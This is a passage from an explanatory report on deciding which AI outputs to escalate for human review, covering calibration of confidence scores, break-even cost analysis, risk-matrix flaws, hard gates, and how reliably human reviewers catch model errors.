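At other prices, the simple score can be better than the predictor. If a review cost £4 and an error £1,000, the simple score's 183 extra reviews would cost £732 and catch 12 more errors, which would otherwise cost £12,000. With a looser cut-off, the predictor would probably be better again, because it ranks outputs more accurately. Its *AUROC*, the standard measure of ranking, was 93%, compared with 84% for the simple score. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

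The predictor had the best AUROC for all seven models tested on text, but for only three of nine on a set of videos in 12 languages. The video tests had just 45 errors each, so small differences mean little. The researchers also chose how many errors to include in each test set. In live moderation, where errors may be rarer, a smaller share of the escalated outputs would probably be wrong.

Scores can also come from reviewers' past corrections. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, used them to check how GPT-5-mini had divided cancer patients' histories into successive lines of treatment. Clinicians had already done this for 136 patients, so the researchers could simulate different orders of review. They measured how many patients clinicians would have to review before no more than 5% of the whole group had an unreviewed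 history containing any mistake by the model.

| Order of review | Share reviewed to reach 5% | Unreviewed patients with no mistakes, after 28% reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.9% | 70.1% |
| Lowest stated confidence first | 62.2% | 77.7% |
| Least support from past corrections first | 44.6% | 85.4% |
| Wrong patients only (an oracle) | 29.8% | 93.6% |

Stated confidence did poorly because the model rated its confidence at eight out of ten or higher for 96% of its decisions. Past corrections were more informative because the errors were concentrated in a few kinds of decision. Changes involving a stem-cell transplant made up 8.7% of all treatment changes but 34% of the errors, often because the records didn't state why the patient had the transplant.

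The method groups similar decisions and estimates the chance that each one is wrong as

(*e* + 4π) / (*n* + 4),

where *n* is the number of similar decisions that clinicians have checked, *e* is the number they overturned, and π is a starting estimate from how consistently they treat that kind of change. With few checks the estimate stays close to π, and with many it approaches the observed rate. Its expected calibration error was 0.058, against 0.278 for stated confidence.

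The formula's estimate is accurate enough for a 5% target, but relying on it would be dangerous when errors are serious. If clinicians have checked 29 similar decisions and agreed with the model every time, the estimate is below 0.4%, because the same 29 agreements reduce both π and the observed rate. But the 95% upper bound from those 29 checks is almost 10%.

The workload in practice would also be higher than 44.6%, because a hospital can't see the remaining errors and would have to rely on the method's own estimate of them. That estimate typically reached 5% only after clinicians had reviewed 56% of patients, compared with 84% when using stated confidence. The advantage over stated confidence is large whether the errors are observed or estimated, but the evidence comes from one disease and one database, and the 100 simulated groups all drew on the same 136 patients.

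Chatrath and colleagues asked how much review an agent needs to meet a reliability target. They used half of their 750 patient-record audits to choose each system's confidence cut-off and the other half to test it. A system qualified if a 95% lower bound on the share of correct verdicts after review was at least 76%. They assumed reviewers would get 90% of the escalated cases right.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its cases to reviewers to qualify, while Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence scores were better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 68% against 60%. Across the 16 systems, accuracy and AUROC were almost unrelated, so a company can't assume that an accurate model will also give useful confidence scores.

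Sonnet 5 reached 85.6% reliability when people reviewed 29.6% of its cases. If its unaided accuracy was the same in both halves of the data, random selection would have required reviewing about 75% of cases to match that. This is decent evidence for ranking cases by stated confidence when all errors are equally serious.

The exact review shares are less reliable, partly because coarse scores leave few cut-offs to choose from. Gemini-3.1-Pro's scores took only five values, and the only suitable cut-off sent everything to a person. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen had the better ranking. But Qwen needed 61.9% review and MiniMax only 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest available cut-off overshot the target by 11 points. A cut-off that only just meets the target on old data also tends to fail on new data. When the researchers chose cut-offs with a five-point margin, 95%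 of policies qualified across the targets they tried, compared with 46% without the margin.

None of the systems helps much when the stakes are high. Fewer than 90% of the verdicts above the cut-off were right, however strict the cut-off was. If reviewers are dependable and each review costs £4, a company should therefore check all of these audits once an error costs more than £40.

### One cut-off for different groups

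A score can be accurate on average and still be wrong for a particular group. Suppose the model gives all 700 outputs in classes A and C an error probability of 0.2%, and 1.4 of them are wrong on an average day, exactly as predicted. If one of those errors falls in class C, that class has an error probability of 1% and an expected loss of £10 per output, not £2. The company then wrongly stops reviewing class C, even though the score is perfectly calibrated. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) explains that standard corrections use only the confidence score, so they can't separate two groups that share a score.

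The accuracy of a model's uncertainty can vary by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found calibration errors averaging about 21 points across languages for Qwen 2.5 and 34 for Mistral, both older open models. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer services that choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each. The test used 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, and accepted answers with a probability of at least 90%. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly identified a request for the time in English with a probability of 98%. It also identified the Swahili and Javanese versions correctly, but with probabilities of 52% and 30%, so both would go to a person.

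When a service answered a request correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average across three services. With gpt-6-luna, 32% of all Swahili requests went to a person although the answer was right, compared with 22% of English ones. Accepted answers were rarely wrong in any language, so the harm here is delay for some customers and wasted work for reviewers. The danger was greater in a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where up to 29% of accepted answers were wrong in Urdu.

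Models should be less confident in languages where they are less accurate, which explains part of the gap. But when Yao and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language, aiming for a 5% error rate among accepted answers, the share of requests accepted was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than in the average language. Translating requests into English first almost closed the gap at the 90% threshold, but not at the shared 5% error target. For gpt-6-luna, expected calibration error did not differ detectably between languages, so a company that monitored only that measure would have missed the problem.

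Details about a person can also make a model less accurate without much change in its confidence. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, added one sentence about the patient's sexual orientation or religion to 2,364 medical exam questions and measured confidence by how well ten answers agreed. When the sentence described the patient as homosexual, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by three percentage points while its confidence barely moved. If an error cost £1,000, that drop would add £30 to the expected loss of each answer, with almost no change in the confidence score. In one written answer, GPT-5.1 correctly explained a patient's kidney failure without the sentence, but with it gave an explanation involving HIV, and its confidence remained high.

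The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.1 lost 1.4 points of accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, and its *Brier score*, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, worsened by 6%. OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, lost 7.2 points, and its Brier score worsened by 32%. A Brier score can worsen simply because accuracy falls, so these percentages overstate the damage to calibration. Deleting such details isn't safe, since they are sometimes medically relevant.

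A company can check groups separately, but each group then needs its own evidence. Confirming 99.6% accuracy in each of five languages takes 748 checks per language, with no errors found.

### Calibration after a change

Uncertainty scores that match a model's past errors may not match its future ones. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) gives an extreme example, a classifier that estimates whether a video model has seen enough of a clip to answer a question. Its calibration error was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data but 0.81 on an outside benchmark. With the old threshold, only 14% of its judgements on the benchmark were right. A threshold chosen for the new data raised this to 87%, but the two figures add up to about 100%, as they would if the old threshold gave one verdict on nearly every clip and the new threshold gave the opposite one. The score itself may therefore have contributed little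 to the improvement.

If only the overall error rate has changed, the company can correct its scores with a formula. It converts each error probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and multiplies them by

(new average odds of an error) / (old average odds of an error).

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends this kind of adjustment and warns that calibration can deteriorate faster than accuracy. In the moderation test above, one decision in six was wrong, so the odds of an error were 0.2. If only 2% of decisions are wrong in live use, the odds fall to about 0.02, and a score that meant an 80% error probability in the test now means about 29%. A review that costs 64% as much as an error is worthwhile at 80% but not at 29%. The correction assumes that right outputs still get the same mix of scores as in the test, and that wrong outputs do too. It also requires the new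 error rate, which can be estimated from a random floor of reviews.

A more general remedy is *Platt scaling*, which uses outputs with known results to fit a curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. *IDRAAK* (2026) tested systems that detect changes of meaning in technical requirements, and Platt scaling reduced their calibration errors, which were as high as 0.464, to below 0.02. The main test used requirements generated from templates, so results on real documents could be worse. Platt scaling also keeps outputs in their original order, so it can help a company choose a cut-off but can't improve a poor ranking.

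*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises repeating the calibration whenever the subject matter, marking criteria, response format or model generation changes, and testing even small changes to the prompt. It also recommends recording the threshold and software version with each reviewed sample, so that staff can tell whether a change in the error rate comes from the model, the customers or the reviewers' criteria. Ordinary software faults can also make confidence scores wrong. One tool it describes assigned 100% confidence to every label imported from an older file.

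Confidence scores can drift even within one conversation. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models' confidence in the first and fifth turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less confident, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change, yet calibration error rose significantly in two of the three. Thresholds that a company calibrates on single questions may therefore not suit long exchanges.

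Software can look for unfamiliar inputs and escalate more of them, but unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of error. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) found that some unfamiliar inputs were easy, and that the model gave confident wrong answers to some questions that resembled familiar ones. Its method therefore doesn't treat unfamiliarity as an error probability. It uses two thresholds, one that has passed a statistical test on familiar data and one that has passed on deliberately altered data, and switches to the more cautious one when it detects a change. A false alarm leads to some extra reviews, and an undetected change leaves the old threshold in place.

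## Whether the cost of an error can be stated

Even with accurate error probabilities, the claims company has to state what each error would cost. This is easy when the system overpays someone by £1,000, but much harder when a letter reveals a customer's illness to an employer or wrongly accuses the customer of fraud. A common objection to the expected-loss rule is that harm to health, rights or reputation has no agreed price, so any cost the company assigns to it is made up.

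American regulators meet the same objection when they weigh a new rule's costs against its benefits. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, separates three forms of it. Officials may lack facts, such as how many people the rule would help. They may know what people would pay for a benefit but doubt that this is the right measure. For example, if people in wheelchairs would pay $200 a year to use public toilets without help, that doesn't settle what access is worth, because disability law grants them the right regardless of what they would pay. Or officials may think that dignity and money are too different in kind for any sum to be equivalent to dignity.

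Sunstein agrees that money can't express these differences, but points out that a government spends a particular amount on each goal whether or not it acknowledges a price. Similarly, a company that releases class D outputs unreviewed acts as though a wrong one costs less than £40, even if nobody has written that figure down.

### Break-even costs

The £40 comes from rearranging the expected-loss rule. With error probability *p*, error cost *L* and review cost *c*, a review is worthwhile when

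*L* > *c*/*p*.

The right-hand side is the *break-even cost*, the harm an error must do before the review pays for itself.

| Class | Error probability | Break-even cost | Error cost assumed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | £200 | £10 |
| B | 20% | £20 | £10 |
| C | 2% | £200 | £1,000 |
| D | 10% | £40 | £1,000 |

Two managers can therefore agree to review class D without agreeing on how much an error costs. One might put the cost of a wrong decision on a disputed payment at £500 and the other at £20,000, but both figures are above £40. A third might refuse to name a figure and still accept that the cost is more than £40.

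It gets harder to agree on whether to review an output as errors get rarer. Suppose a letter has a 0.5% chance of revealing a medical condition to the wrong person. Review is worth its cost if the harm is valued above £800, and most people would probably value it higher than that. If the chance is one in 10,000, the threshold rises to £40,000. Managers who value the harm at £10,000 and £100,000 will then disagree about whether to review the letter.

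Break-even costs can also expose inconsistent decisions. If the company reviews letters with a 1% chance of a privacy breach, it is treating a breach as costing at least £400. If it releases other letters without review when they have a 5% chance of a similar breach, it is treating a breach as costing at most £80. At least one of these decisions must be wrong, whatever a breach costs.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees US regulation, tells agencies to ask how small a rule's unpriced benefits could be before the rule stopped being worthwhile. In 2014 the Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new vehicles at a cost of $546 million to $620 million, although the benefits it could price came to $265 million to $396 million. The department also pointed to benefits it could not price, such as sparing parents the anguish of killing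 their own child. Sunstein notes that it did no formal break-even analysis, which would have tested whether those benefits were worth the shortfall of about $200 million.

To answer such questions, Sunstein suggests looking for a lower or upper bound on the harm, or for a similar harm that already has a price. For instance, officials value a statistical life at about $9 million because people pay about $90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. The $9 million figure could serve as an upper bound for many harms short of death. A claims company could use its past compensation payments similarly. Where no bound or comparison exists, Sunstein thinks the agency should say what information is missing and under what conditions the rule would be justified.

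In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) doubts that the bounds would be reliable. Agencies use break-even analysis when they can't estimate a harm well, and in those cases they may not be able to bound it either. The prices used for comparison may also be unreliable. One official analysis valued the rape of an adult prisoner at $310,000 or $480,000. By Farber's calculation, these figures imply that a person would accept a one-in-a-hundred annual chance of rape for about $4,000 in extra pay, and he sees no particular reason to believe that.

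These doubts matter most when the break-even cost is close to the proposed bounds. For class D, a bound could be badly wrong and still be above £40. Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomes break-even analysis unless it diverts effort from measuring the benefits. A company could first calculate the break-even cost for every category, then pay for better estimates only where its managers' figures fall on both sides of that cost.

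### Multiplying scores from 1 to 5

Many organisations avoid putting a price on errors by scoring their likelihood and severity and multiplying the scores. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for developers of general-purpose AI, describes a typical scheme. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 1%, and a score of 5 means a chance above 90%. Severity runs from 1, for mild inconvenience, to 5, for a death or a loss of more than $10 million.

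Multiplying likelihood scores by cost scores can put cases in the wrong order. Suppose one case has a 1% chance of an error costing £10,000, scored 2 for likelihood and 5 for cost, and another has a 20% chance of an error costing £100, scored 4 and 3. The second case has the higher product, 12 against 10, but its expected loss is only £20, against £100 for the first.

| Case | Likelihood score | Cost score | Product | Expected loss |
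|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, expensive error | 2 | 5 | 10 | £100 |
| Common, cheaper error | 4 | 3 | 12 | £20 |

A reviewer with time for one case would take the second, even though the first has five times the expected loss. The scores are *ordinal*, which means they rank the levels but don't measure the distances between them. Moving from 3 to 5 on the cost scale multiplies the score by less than two but the cost by a hundred. The product also has no unit, so the company can't compare a score of 12 with the £4 cost of a review.

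*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example based on a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The standard would give the ten-pound spill the higher rating, although the smaller leak loses 52.5 pounds a week.

A *risk matrix* is a grid of likelihood against severity, with a priority such as low, medium or high in each cell. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. Very different risks can get the same rating, and two users can give the same risk opposite ratings. When more severe hazards tend to be less likely, using a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

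Suppose a risk matrix uses likelihood and severity scores from 0 to 1, with "high" starting at 0.5, and every hazard's likelihood is 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with severity 0.6 has likelihood 0.15, so its risk (likelihood times severity) is 0.09, but the matrix rates it medium because its severity is high. A hazard with severity 0.4 has likelihood 0.35 and a risk of 0.14, but the matrix rates it low because both scores are below 0.5. Every hazard rated low in this example is at least as risky as every hazard rated medium.

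The claims company has something like this pattern, since its class B errors are common and cheap and its class C errors are rare and expensive. A two-by-two matrix would rate both classes medium, but a class C output has ten times the expected loss of a class B output, and only class C is worth reviewing.

Risk matrices may do less damage in practice than the theory suggests. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, placed 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusion in a matrix. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), so Cox's problem could have arisen. The "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk, but they found risks in the wrong order only after adding invented cases from a curve fitted to the data. No infection ranked above medium, which made this a fairly easy test.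 They would use matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them. That is reasonable for starting a discussion, but it doesn't help a company that needs software to sort a thousand outputs a day.

An organisation that wants to keep scores can make each step on both scales stand for a tenfold increase and add the scores instead of multiplying them. This works because the logarithm of *pL* is the logarithm of *p* plus the logarithm of *L*. The ranking will still be rough, because two cases with the same total can differ almost a hundredfold in expected loss.

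### How the car industry dropped its priority number

Car makers use *failure mode and effects analysis* to list the ways a part could fail and decide which to fix first. For decades, engineers scored each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. They multiplied the three scores to get a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000.

In 2019 the American and German industry associations replaced this number in their joint handbook. Gray (2019), the American association's director of quality products, explains in the presentation *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* that the number gave every factor equal weight and couldn't separate combinations with the same product. A failure with severity 10, occurrence 2 and detection 4 scores 80, and so does one with severity 2, occurrence 10 and detection 4. The new handbook lists all 1,000 combinations in a table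 and assigns each a high, medium or low priority, giving most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. A standard from SAE, an engineering body, had already played down using a priority-number threshold as the main reason to act.

*PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on checks in proton therapy, still uses the old number while conceding that it is not reliable for setting priorities, particularly when severity is high and occurrence is low. In AI, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to get a score from 1 to 64. The evaluation gave the developer's framework 0% for defining its method precisely, partly because it was unclear where the component scores came from.

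The car industry's replacement is only a partial model for choosing AI outputs to review. Quality Digest (2020) praises the new method for being qualitative, whereas the old occurrence scores stood for failure probabilities. A qualitative method may suit a part nobody has built yet, but an organisation with thousands of past outputs can estimate probabilities and would lose information by reducing them to three priority levels.

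### Rare and catastrophic errors

Real probabilities and costs avoid the trouble with scores, but the expected loss can still depend almost entirely on a guess about how likely a very rare error is. Suppose any routine reply might expose the records of every customer, at a cost of £10 million. If the chance is one in ten million, this adds £1 to each reply's expected loss, and the company should leave class A unreviewed. If it is one in a million, it adds £10, and the company should review all 600 replies a day. To show that the chance is below the break-even figure of one in 2.5 million, the company would need about 7.5 million checks without such an error, which would take more than 20 years at 1,000 outputs a day.

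Farber warns that break-even analysis can also go wrong if people ask only whether the harm will probably exceed the break-even cost. If a class C error has a 95% chance of costing £20 and a 5% chance of costing £10,000, it will probably cost far less than the £200 break-even figure, but its average cost is £519, so the review is worthwhile. Farber adds that an agency may approve similar projects for years without a disaster and come to treat a small risk as no risk.

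Averages can hide serious failures that have already happened. Lonkar proves that, under any weighted average of several quality measures, one system can score higher overall than another while doing worse on a critical measure. For example, if the claims company used a new model that got every class A and B output right and every class D output wrong, the system would make 52 errors a day instead of 69. Its accuracy would rise from 93.1% to 94.8%, but its expected loss would rise from £7,620 to £52,000.

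### Hard gates

A *hard gate* sends every output in a named category to a person, whatever its score. The company might gate any letter that accuses a customer of fraud, or any action that deletes records with no backup. Some gates come from the law, and others from a decision that certain rights shouldn't depend on a calculation.

Lonkar gives an invented example in which a system reads a payroll payment of 480,000 rupees on a bank statement as money coming in instead of going out. The digits are right, so a measure of reading accuracy would barely change, but the running balance no longer adds up. The failed check sends the statement to a reviewer, and the accounting software can't record the payment until the reviewer resolves the problem. This gate doesn't rely on the model's confidence. A gate works best when it depends on something ordinary software can check, such as the size of a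 payment or the type of command, because a model that misjudges an output may also misjudge its category.

Lonkar also proposes error limits for whole systems. A system may process documents automatically only if the upper bound on its error rate for each critical item, such as an amount, currency or account number, is below a set limit. A low error rate on one item can't make up for a high one on another.

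Each gate seems minor, so organisations can easily add too many. Suppose staff have time for 150 reviews a day, and the company requires review of 60 routine replies because they mention a bereavement. These displace 60 reviews from class C. The gated reviews avoid £12 of expected loss, but the displaced ones would have avoided £1,200, so the company's total expected loss rises from £1,220 to £2,408 a day. At a 2% error rate, the gate is worthwhile only if a mistake in a letter to a bereaved customer does at least £1,000 of harm. Managers may well think that it does, but they should see the figure before they approve the gate.

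OMB once proposed telling agencies not to use unpriced effects as "trump cards", especially when the measured benefits overwhelmingly favoured another option. The Center for Effective Government objected in its *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis* that the term was unclear and that agencies would ignore whatever they couldn't price. Both sides have a point. A hard gate is a trump card, and it is meant to be one for a few irreversible or rights-related errors. But if gates send a third of all outputs to review, staff have little time left for outputs that are more likely to do harm.

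### Testing the chosen costs

For everything outside the gates, the company can test how much its cost figures matter by changing them and recalculating. The last column of this table gives the total if the company keeps reviewing classes C and D whatever the true costs are.

| Cost of an error in A or B | Cost of an error in C or D | Cheapest policy | Total under that policy | Total if it reviews C and D |
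|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £1,000 | Review C and D | £1,220 | £1,220 |
| £10 | £5,000 | Review C and D | £1,220 | £1,220 |
| £10 | £100 | Review D | £1,020 | £1,220 |
| £30 | £1,000 | Review B, C and D | £1,960 | £2,460 |
| £30 | £100 | Review B and D | £1,760 | £2,460 |

Reviewing classes C and D remains the cheapest policy as long as a small error costs less than £20 and a large one more than £200. The £1,000 estimate for a large error could therefore be five times too high without changing the decision, but the decision would change if a small error cost more than twice the estimated £10. Managers would do better to find out what a bad routine letter costs than to argue about the £1,000, as they will probably want to. A rough figure is enough, because misjudging the cost near the break-even point wastes little money. If a small error really cost £21, leaving class B unreviewed would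 waste only £50 a day.

A report on the policy can state these limits, for example that class C goes to review as long as an error costs more than £200, that the company's estimate is £1,000, and that the lowest figure anyone proposed was £400. Lonkar advises fixing and publishing severity weights before testing a system, then trying plausible alternatives. Otherwise, someone could choose weights to get the result they want. Lonkar would use monetary figures only where evidence supports them, and elsewhere report how often errors occur at each level of severity. The level should depend on how people will use the output, since a wrong date matters little in a search index but a great deal if it sets a legal deadline.

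When a cost is very uncertain, the report should give a range, so that readers can check whether a decision would be the same at both ends. In 2010, for example, the US government estimated the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $23, with a range of $6 to $66. In 2013 it raised the central estimate to about $36.

The report should also show how bad a single day could be. Krisper recommends entering a range for each quantity, simulating many outcomes and plotting a *loss-exceedance curve*, which shows the chance that losses will exceed any given amount. If the company released class C unreviewed, it would lose £2,000 on an average day and at least £5,000 on about one day in 20, assuming errors occur independently. If a single fault could make dozens of payments wrong at once, the worst days could be far more expensive even if the average stayed the same.

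## Whether reviewers correct the cases they are sent

Sending class C to reviewers protects the company from those bad days only if the reviewers notice the wrong payments. Most of the totals so far are based on the assumption that reviewers notice every error and never make a right output wrong. Real reviewers miss some errors, especially when errors are rare, and sometimes change an output that was right.

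### The loss that remains after review

Let *r* be the chance that an output is wrong after a person has reviewed it. The original rule compares the expected loss, *pL*, with the review cost, *c*. A review now also leaves an expected loss of *rL*, so it is worthwhile only if

*pL* > *c* + *rL*.

This condition compares the machine's expected loss with the person's, as before. Lonkar derives the same condition in terms of the system's confidence, which must be below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L* for a review to be worthwhile. If that threshold is zero or less, no output is worth reviewing, however unsure the system is.

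The remaining errors are of two kinds. If reviewers miss a share *m* of the wrong outputs (one minus the catch rate) and spoil a share *f* of the right ones, then

*r* = *pm* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

In class C, 2% of outputs are wrong and an error costs £1,000. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 0.4% of outputs stay wrong. If they also make false corrections to 1% of the right outputs, that adds 0.98%, for an error rate of 1.38%. The expected loss per output falls from £20 to £13.80, so the review avoids £6.20 and is still worth its £4 cost. If they make false corrections to 2% of the right outputs, the error rate rises to 2.36%, and review adds £3.60 to the expected loss per output on top of its £4 cost.

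False corrections matter so much in class C because it has 49 right outputs for every wrong one. Reviewing class C stops being worthwhile once reviewers spoil more than about 1.2% of the right outputs. In class D, where one output in ten is wrong, a review still avoids £62 of loss when reviewers spoil 2% of the right outputs.

The next table applies the same catch rate and false-correction rates to all four classes. The assumed loss from a false correction is the same as from one of the system's own errors.

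| Policy | Perfect reviewers | 80% caught, 1% spoiled | 80% caught, 2% spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | £7,620 | £7,620 | £7,620 |
| Random 15% | £7,077 | £7,532 | £7,758 |
| Review D | £2,820 | £4,270 | £4,720 |
| Review C and D | £1,220 | £4,050 | £5,480 |
| Review everything | £4,000 | £7,033 | £8,542 |

With the weakest reviewers, reviewing a random 15% of cases or all of them costs more than reviewing none, and the company should review only class D. Even with the better reviewers, the cheapest policy costs more than three times what it would with perfect reviewers. For this company, improving the reviewers' work could be worth far more than refining the cut-off.

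False corrections are also fairly cheap to remove, because they occur only in outputs that a reviewer has changed. At the 1% rate, reviewers change about 2.6 of the 100 class C outputs a day, 1.6 of them rightly and one wrongly. A second check of every change would cost about £10 a day, while the false corrections cost about £980. A second reviewer who spotted only half of the false corrections would save £490 a day, as long as the reviewer rarely undid a good correction.

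### Ranking by the loss a review avoids

With imperfect reviewers, the saving from reviewing an output becomes (*p* − *r*)*L* − *c*, and the best order for review ranks outputs by this saving. This order would match the ranking by expected loss if reviewers had the same catch rate on every output and made no false corrections.

When the cases that are hard for the model are also hard for people, ranking cases by expected loss differs from ranking them by the loss that review avoids. Suppose a disputed payment has a 10% chance of being wrong and depends on a contract clause that reviewers usually misread, so they catch only 20% of the errors. Another has a 5% chance of being wrong, but reviewers catch 90% of the errors by looking up the customer's account. If an error costs £1,000 in either case, the first has twice the expected loss (£100 against £50), but reviewing it avoids only £20, while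 reviewing the second avoids £45.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, found that people were much more likely to be wrong on cases the model had also got wrong. They asked 198 people recruited online to judge whether photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person saw 80 images that a selection rule had deferred because the model was unsure, and the model was right on half of them. When the screen didn't show the model's answer, people were right on 66.3% of the images the model had got right, but on only 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is about what they would have scored by guessing at random.

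If these people's answers replaced the model's, they would correct half of its errors and change a third of its right answers to wrong ones. The researchers had balanced the images for the experiment, but among all the images that the rule deferred, the model was right 57.7% of the time. At the same rates, people would be right about 60% of the time, a gain of only two percentage points. Volunteers who had labelled the photographs earlier were right about 96% of the time on a much broader set. They were different people, but a manager who used their average as the catch rate on deferred images would probably be far too optimistic.

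A company can estimate catch rates separately for each kind of output, as it does error probabilities. An output with a high expected loss and a low catch rate may need more than an ordinary review, such as a specialist or another source of information.

### Errors that reviewers seldom see

People miss more errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes the original laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched pictures for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

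In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. Including the added ones, about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 images in a single laboratory session, where half showed cancer.

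| Setting | Share with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal clinical work | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory session | 50% | 12% | 27% |

All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the signs were visible. The difference in healthy cases flagged could be due to chance.

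Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the frequency of cancer. Also, 15 misses out of 50 is compatible with a true miss rate from about 19% to 44%. But if anything, radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real, and the result fits many laboratory experiments. This is good evidence that rarity increases misses in visual search. It seems likely that the same applies to reading letters and payment records, though none of these experiments tested that.

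Because of this effect, reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when a better model makes errors rarer. If an update cuts the number of errors by nine-tenths, for example, a catch rate that the company measured with the old model could be too high for the new one.

Researchers have found few good remedies. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried several, including pairing searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets, and these also caused more false alarms. For class C, the extra false alarms could outweigh the benefit. Raising the catch rate from 70% to 88%, the difference between the two mammography settings, would avoid another £3.60 per output, but a rise in false corrections of less than 0.4 percentage points would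 cancel that gain.

Planting known errors, as the researchers did in the hospital, is a good way to measure a catch rate, and Evans and colleagues suggest making it part of routine quality checks. About 60 planted errors are enough to measure a catch rate of 80% to within ten percentage points. The company has to keep the planted outputs from reaching customers, and it should plant them slowly enough that errors don't become common. It shouldn't count on planting to make reviewers more alert. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting such cases led to no more cancers being detected than having two people read each image.

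Measuring false corrections takes more work. To estimate a 1% rate to within half a percentage point, the company needs to know what reviewers did with about 1,500 correct outputs. It can recheck only the outputs that reviewers changed if it can assume that the ones they left unchanged were correct.

### Seeing the machine's answer

People who review an AI draft normally see it before forming their own judgement, and this can pull their judgement towards the draft. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output when it is wrong.

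In the wildlife experiment, people saw some images with the model's answer but were not told that the model had deferred. Their accuracy on the ones that the model had got wrong was 41.9%, worse than guessing. Seeing the answer lowered their accuracy on those images by 8.7 percentage points and raised it by 5.1 points on the images that the model had got right. Bondi and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the overlap between the images that are hard for the model and those that are hard for people. People already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so seeing its answer could change more of their judgments when it was wrong. The answer also influenced them more when they were unsure.

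Bondi and colleagues conclude that showing reviewers the model's answer did harm, and this was true in their test set, which had equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. Reviewers who saw the answer missed more errors but made fewer false corrections. Reviewers usually see far more right outputs than wrong ones. If both effects were the same size elsewhere, showing the answer would improve overall accuracy whenever more than about 63% of the reviewed outputs were right. All four of the company's classes are above that level. The experiment is too unlike office work to settle the matter, but it suggests that hiding the model's answer would help most when the model is wrong about as often as it is right.

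For a yes-or-no decision, a company could ask reviewers to record their own answer before they see the system's. This would be much harder for a long letter, since the reviewer would have to write one from scratch.

### Being told that the system deferred

Simulations of deferral usually assume that people decide a deferred case as they would if no AI were involved. This assumption failed in two experiments, in opposite directions.

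In the wildlife study, telling people that the model had deferred, without showing them its answer, raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues think people may have inferred that the image was difficult and looked more carefully.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues studied 259 hospital clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). Each clinician read nine cases and chose treatments for each patient. The cases came from a pool of 45 based on real patients who had trouble breathing because of pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease or some combination of these. The first three cases came without AI. In the other six, one randomly chosen group saw an AI score for every condition, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of incorrect scores. The researchers also withheld a few correct scores,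 about 11% of all those withheld, to imitate an imperfect selection method.

The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's score was wrong or the method would have withheld it.

| What the clinician saw | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's score | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| The message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

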